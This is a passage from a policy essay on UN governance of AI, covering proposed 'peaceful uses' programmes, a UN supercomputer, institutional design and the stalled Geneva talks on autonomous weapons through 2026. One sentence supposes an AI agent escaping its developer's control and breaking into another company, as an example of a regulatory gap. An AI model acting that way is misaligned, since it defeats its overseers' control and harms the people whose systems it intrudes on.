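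He also suggests that future institutions run programmes for the "peaceful uses of AI", a phrase familiar from nuclear diplomacy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons, and the IAEA helps poorer countries with uses such as radiotherapy. Garcia's programmes would spread technology, support locally owned research and deploy AI systems in poor countries.

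In the nuclear bargain, countries accept inspection and get help in return, but Garcia describes only the help. He also does not define "peaceful", which is harder to do for AI than for a radiotherapy machine. Software that finds diseased crops in satellite pictures can find tanks with fairly little modification.

### A UN supercomputer

If the UN built one of these machines with 10,000 advanced AI chips, the chips alone would cost about $300 million, assuming $30,000 each, roughly the price of a leading chip in 2024. The building, cooling, networking and electricity would be extra, and the UN would want to replace the chips after perhaps five years. The machine could adapt existing models to local languages or run large medical studies, but it would be far smaller than those of the leading companies and could not compete at the frontier.

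The money is unlikely to come from the regular UN budget, where Camelli and de Mooij found no new funds even for the Dialogue, so donors would have to pay. The advisory body's proposed fund for AI capacity could cover the chips, but they would use up most of a year's money if the fund received $350 million a year, the low end of the estimate. Guterres's Global Fund would be another source if the Assembly creates it.

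Donors have paid for a shared resource this way before. Governments and a charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett gave about $150 million for a uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, which the IAEA owns and from which countries can buy reactor fuel if their normal supply fails. A supercomputer would be harder to fund this way because it has running costs every day, whereas uranium can be stored for decades, and donors usually prefer paying for new facilities to covering their electricity bills.

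The country hosting the machine would need cheap, reliable power, good connections and a government that others trust. Camelli and de Mooij cite UN telecommunications agency figures showing that more than 150 countries have no major AI computing centre, so the countries that most need the machine are often the least able to run it. Brazil, which has plenty of hydropower, would be a plausible host, although Garcia does not suggest it. "Multilateral jurisdiction" might mean that the machine has the legal immunity of other UN property, so that local police could not search it for a foreign researcher's data, although the host could still cut off its power.

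An equal split of the machine among the UN's 193 members would give each country about 52 chips, enough to adapt a modest model but not to train a large one. Many countries would leave their share idle because they lack trained people. If a committee of scientists chose the best projects, countries with strong universities, such as India and Brazil, would probably get most of the computing time. A sensible compromise would reserve part of the machine for the poorest countries and send engineers to help them use it. Even a provider of computers would have to do some inspecting, to check that users were not designing weapons.

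**Export controls.** Since 2022 the United States has required licences for the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The UN might get chips for a machine in Brazil or Switzerland without much difficulty, but problems would arise when researchers from China, Russia or Iran applied to use it. The United States could approve the chips only on condition that those researchers were excluded. The UN could hardly agree to that, since its main claim to run the machine is that it includes everyone. Buying Chinese chips instead would make the project depend on China and put the UN in the middle of the rivalry that Garcia wants developing countries to avoid.

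Controls can apply to software too. PassBlue reported that after the American government suspended Anthropic's most capable model, it restored access for about a hundred institutions, all American. Users of a UN machine might therefore have to rely on published models that anyone can run. These would probably be good enough for much work in health and farming.

A modest machine looks feasible, but the United States would have a lot of influence over whether it was built and who could use it. Buying cloud time would be cheaper and faster, but most of the big providers are American or Chinese and would be subject to their own governments' rules.

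### One agency or many bodies?

In 2023 three founders of OpenAI suggested an "IAEA" for superintelligence, and Guterres supported the idea. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment thought a single institution unlikely and expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge.

Garcia sees much the same picture as the Carnegie researchers. He describes today's arrangements as a "multilayered digital governance complex", but worries that it is fragmenting and says it is sometimes at odds with the search for alternatives under the UN. He differs from the Carnegie researchers mostly in attitude. They forecast what governments will probably end up with, while he wants the UN to give these arrangements more of a centre.

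Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, opposes a single agency because AI raises such different problems in different fields that one organisation is unlikely to handle them all well. He would instead update the institutions the UN already has. For example, the World Health Organization might deal with medical AI and ICAO with AI in aircraft. Garcia does not ask for a single agency either; he writes of "institutions" in the plural. But he counts institutions among the things that are missing, which suggests that he would not be content with updating the existing ones.

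Existing UN agencies know their fields, and governments can give them more work without a new treaty. But relying on these agencies leaves a gap when a danger belongs to no particular field. For example, no UN agency has clear responsibility for an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company.

Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* for a new international AI agency, so that a handful of companies or powerful states do not decide the technology's direction alone, a concern Garcia would recognise. They wrote as the first Dialogue opened and hoped it would begin the work. A new agency would still need the consent of those powerful states before it could inspect anything in their territory.

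Governments could settle some of this when they review the Global Digital Compact, a review Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. They could renew the Panel and the Dialogue, have the Dialogue negotiate an agreed text, or begin work on an international legal instrument on AI. They could also decide that the two bodies have failed and close them.

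## Autonomous weapons as a test of UN negotiation

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue leave out military AI, but states have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. Weapons are a good test of Garcia's position because the lack of a forum cannot explain slow progress. They are also a hard test, because the governments building the weapons have the most to lose from limits, and the forum's rules let any one of them block an agreement. Failure on weapons would not prove that the UN must fail on civilian AI, where governments are not negotiating over their own defence.

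### How the Group of Governmental Experts works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties can add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. About a third of UN members have not joined, so even this forum is less universal than Garcia would like. The parties created the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017, and set its mandate. The chair drafts a text, governments ask for changes, and the Group adopts a report. The parties then decide what to do with the report. If they ever adopt a protocol, it will bind only the states that join it.

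Both the Group and the parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. A government that opposes a treaty can object in the Group, object again when the parties meet, and finally decline to join. An objector loses nothing by delaying under this rule, so the majority has to keep offering concessions. Garcia found in 2019 that progress was slow, that states still disagreed about definitions, methods and the scope of any negotiations, and that the advanced military powers were wary of severe restrictions.

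States had agreed on a few points by then, including that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that the talks should not hold back civilian AI. Most also wanted "meaningful human control", especially over selecting and attacking targets. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it usually means that a person understands what the weapon is likely to do and has enough time and information to stop it. An officer who approves a list of targets without reading it would not meet that standard.

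Garcia thought the Group might produce a political declaration, a code of conduct or a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on meaningful human control. He thought it might also keep talking and postpone any commitment.

### The comparison with chemical weapons

Garcia took some hope from the history of chemical weapons. Armies once used them in battle, but most of the world now condemns them, so he concluded that political positions are "not immutable".

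The history of chemical weapons partly supports Garcia. After the gas attacks of the First World War, states agreed in 1925 to ban the use of chemical weapons, but many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and all remained free to make and store them. A full ban opened for signature in 1993, and the United States and Russia, which held the largest stocks, both joined. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, negotiated that ban. This helps Garcia's case, though he does not mention it.

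But this took 68 years, and by then the great powers no longer had much need for chemical weapons. Gas drifts with the wind, masks and suits protect trained troops, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are getting more useful every year. Inspectors can also look for chemical weapons factories and stockpiles, whereas the difference between a drone that waits for a human decision and one that does not may be a software setting.

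Blinding lasers are a closer precedent. States banned them in 1995, in a protocol to the same weapons convention, before any army had used them in war. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report on the Geneva talks. But few armies badly wanted blinding lasers, so Garcia's comparison shows that great powers can accept a ban but gives little reason to expect one while they still want the weapon.

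### Why poorer countries might come first

In another essay, "Killed by algorithms", Garcia asks who would face autonomous weapons first. Beyond the Horizon published it around 2021, when he was living in Conakry, the capital of Guinea. Many studies of military AI dealt with rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. Garcia thought poorer countries were in more immediate danger, and his argument runs roughly like this:

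1. Few developing countries can keep up with the great powers' military technology, so the gap will widen.
2. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that governments hesitate to use them. Autonomous weapons come in many forms, and commanders will be able to justify one for almost any occasion.
3. Special forces will probably get them early, and these units often fight covertly in unstable regions, outside the usual rules of engagement.
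4. An attacker that sends machines risks none of its own soldiers. Its leaders pay a lower political price for using force and have less reason to negotiate first.
5. The target has no means of deterring the attack.

Garcia concludes that autonomous weapons would be tested in civil wars, proxy wars and counterinsurgency campaigns in developing countries. In the worst case, he foresees "digital neocolonialism", with a military gap as wide as the one between European empires and their colonies.

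Much depends on the fourth step, which is not specific to autonomy, since a pilot in Nevada who flies a drone over Yemen is already safe. Autonomy mainly makes it possible to use more weapons, because a machine that picks its own targets doesn't need the crew that a remotely piloted drone does.

### Do precise weapons save lives?

Supporters of autonomous weapons say that machines do not panic, tire or take revenge, and so could spare civilians. Garcia calls this the "argument of benevolence". He replies that an enemy can trick the software into hitting the wrong target, and that biased software can mistake civilians for fighters. He also thinks that the moral pain of killing restrains war, and that machines remove that pain. An attacker who claims that a weapon "reduces risk" has decided alone how many civilian deaths are acceptable. In the Global South, he writes, talk of saving lives can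 sound like an excuse for intervention.

The best answer to Garcia compares machines with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. Frightened soldiers sometimes shoot harmless people. A machine has no life to protect, so it could hold fire until a threat was more certain. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a similar argument for years. The United States made a related case in a paper for the Geneva talks in November 2026, arguing, according to 日本時事新聞, that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use it properly and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Garcia's doubts about machines' competence also partly reflect the AI of 2021, which was far weaker than today's.

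Garcia's point about incentives is stronger, because it applies even if the weapons work well. Suppose a weapon halves the civilian deaths in each operation, but governments launch three times as many operations because none of their own soldiers will die. Civilian deaths then rise by half. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the argument remains unsettled.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan

Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, lists Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa as places where autonomous weapons, particularly drones, are increasingly deployed. This is probably too broad, because people still steer most military drones or choose their targets in advance. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that even activists say drones have struck targets independently only in select instances.

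The best-known early case fits Garcia's prediction. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had hunted retreating fighters with weapons that included the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a drone that could attack without a link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen its own target or killed anyone.

The war in Ukraine fits less well. It is the largest testing ground for autonomous weapons, and it is being fought in Europe between two industrial states that have both suffered enormous losses. Both armies use drones that lock on to a target an operator has picked and finish the attack alone if jamming cuts the radio link. Some newer models reportedly search for targets themselves. Jamming and a shortage of soldiers seem to have encouraged autonomy more than any hope of a war without casualties.

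Garcia ends his essay by telling anyone who thinks autonomous weapons reduce risk to "ask the targets". Ukraine is a target, and it also builds autonomous drones. It abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

Gaza is closer to the one-sided war Garcia described, since Israel's technology is far superior. But the best-documented AI systems there, such as Lavender, recommended targets for officers to approve. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on each person, an account the Israeli military disputes. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, but if the report is right, it is hard to call the officers' review meaningful human control.

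In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have both attacked cities with imported drones. The war largely fits Garcia's expectations in that Sudan is poor and outside powers are helping to sustain the fighting, but there is little public evidence that the drones choose their own targets. Both sides have also lost many fighters.

Garcia was roughly right that poor countries would be among the first places where these weapons appeared, but so far they have developed most in a war he did not foresee. He also underestimated how much cheap drones would help weaker forces defend themselves.

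### The votes in New York

The General Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes on a text each autumn before the full Assembly does. The figures for the first three years come from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2026 figures come from 日本時事新聞.

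| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The full Assembly's votes were similar. It adopted the resolutions with 152 votes in favor in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In December 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the official record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

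None of these resolutions limits any weapon. The 2024 text set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time, and the 2026 text called on parties to the weapons convention to move on to negotiations.

The majority has hardly changed in size, but the opposition has become more powerful. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution, and the United States neither opposed it nor abstained. By 2026 the United States and Israel had joined the opponents, while China abstained. Garcia was right that positions can change, but the United States moved away from the result he wanted.

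### The Group's text and the November conference

In 2023 the convention's parties told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), left open whether the result would be binding. The Dutch chair developed a draft over several sessions. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states supported that view.

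The Group adopted its text in early September 2026. It covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, but excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack sets the specific target and the timing. This would probably exclude many of the drones in Ukraine that lock on to an operator's choice. For the weapons it does cover, states should:

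- keep them under a responsible human command;
- limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack;
- be able to stop or disable them where feasible;
- guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much.

The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the Group had mostly restated general principles of existing law. The Red Cross wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. 日本時事新聞 reported that the second ban was left out of the final text despite broad support.

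The parties then met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, held about every five years. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia delayed the opening in a dispute over observers' rights. This was a bad sign for Garcia's hope that civil society can take part alongside states.

The United States wanted a non-binding document because governments could update it easily and would not need to ratify it. It wanted a first version by the end of 2029. Brazil and six other countries (Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding protocol in 2027. Another proposal set 2028 as the deadline for a protocol.

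According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority backed the 2028 plan early in the week. The account is partisan and partly second-hand, because Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the final bargaining took place behind closed doors. Løvold says the majority kept weakening its proposal in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. It replaced the protocol with an instrument that mixed binding and non-binding provisions, and soon stopped asking for a presumption that this instrument would still be a protocol. At around two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

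The Group will now write the instrument by consensus, meeting for ten days a year. Its 2028 report will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. This is a small advance, because the earlier mandate covered only the elements of a text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", ABC News reported, although Secretary-General Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". States have again chosen more talks, one of the four outcomes Garcia listed in 2019.

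### Would the General Assembly do better?

A majority in the General Assembly could open treaty negotiations without the consent of Russia or the United States, and 163 votes is far more than needed. The Assembly acted without consensus in 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty and the Assembly adopted the text by vote within days. China eventually joined, but Russia never signed and the United States never ratified. The Assembly also called the conference that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

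The Assembly could get a treaty written, but it couldn't make the main military powers join. 日本時事新聞 says that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan without limiting its neighbours' weapons.

Treaties can still influence states that do not join them. In talks held outside the UN in 1997, most countries agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The legal trade in mines then nearly disappeared, and the United States almost entirely stopped using them, although it never joined the treaty. The treaty's influence weakened once countries felt threatened. The United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the treaty. Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise than mines because outsiders often cannot tell whether a drone chose its own target.

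Russia's conduct in Geneva suggests that it expects a treaty to matter. It spent a night getting a verb removed from the text, when it could have let the other states write a protocol and then declined to join.

An Assembly treaty would probably do least to restrain Russia, China or the United States in a major war. It might do more in the wars Garcia worried about. The forces fighting in Sudan import their drones, so the exporters' decisions matter more there than whether the United States signs. China and Türkiye, two large drone exporters, abstained in 2024 and might be open to persuasion. France, Germany and Italy, which all have large arms industries, were among 50 states that called for a negotiating mandate in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

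Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty should now pursue it elsewhere. The majority could do this without abandoning the Group. The United States, Russia and China accepted looser limits on mines in a 1996 protocol to the weapons convention, while most other countries later banned them outright. The same approach to autonomous weapons seems better than waiting for 2028, but it would probably leave the countries with the most advanced weapons under the weakest rules. That would be far from the universal consent Garcia wants.
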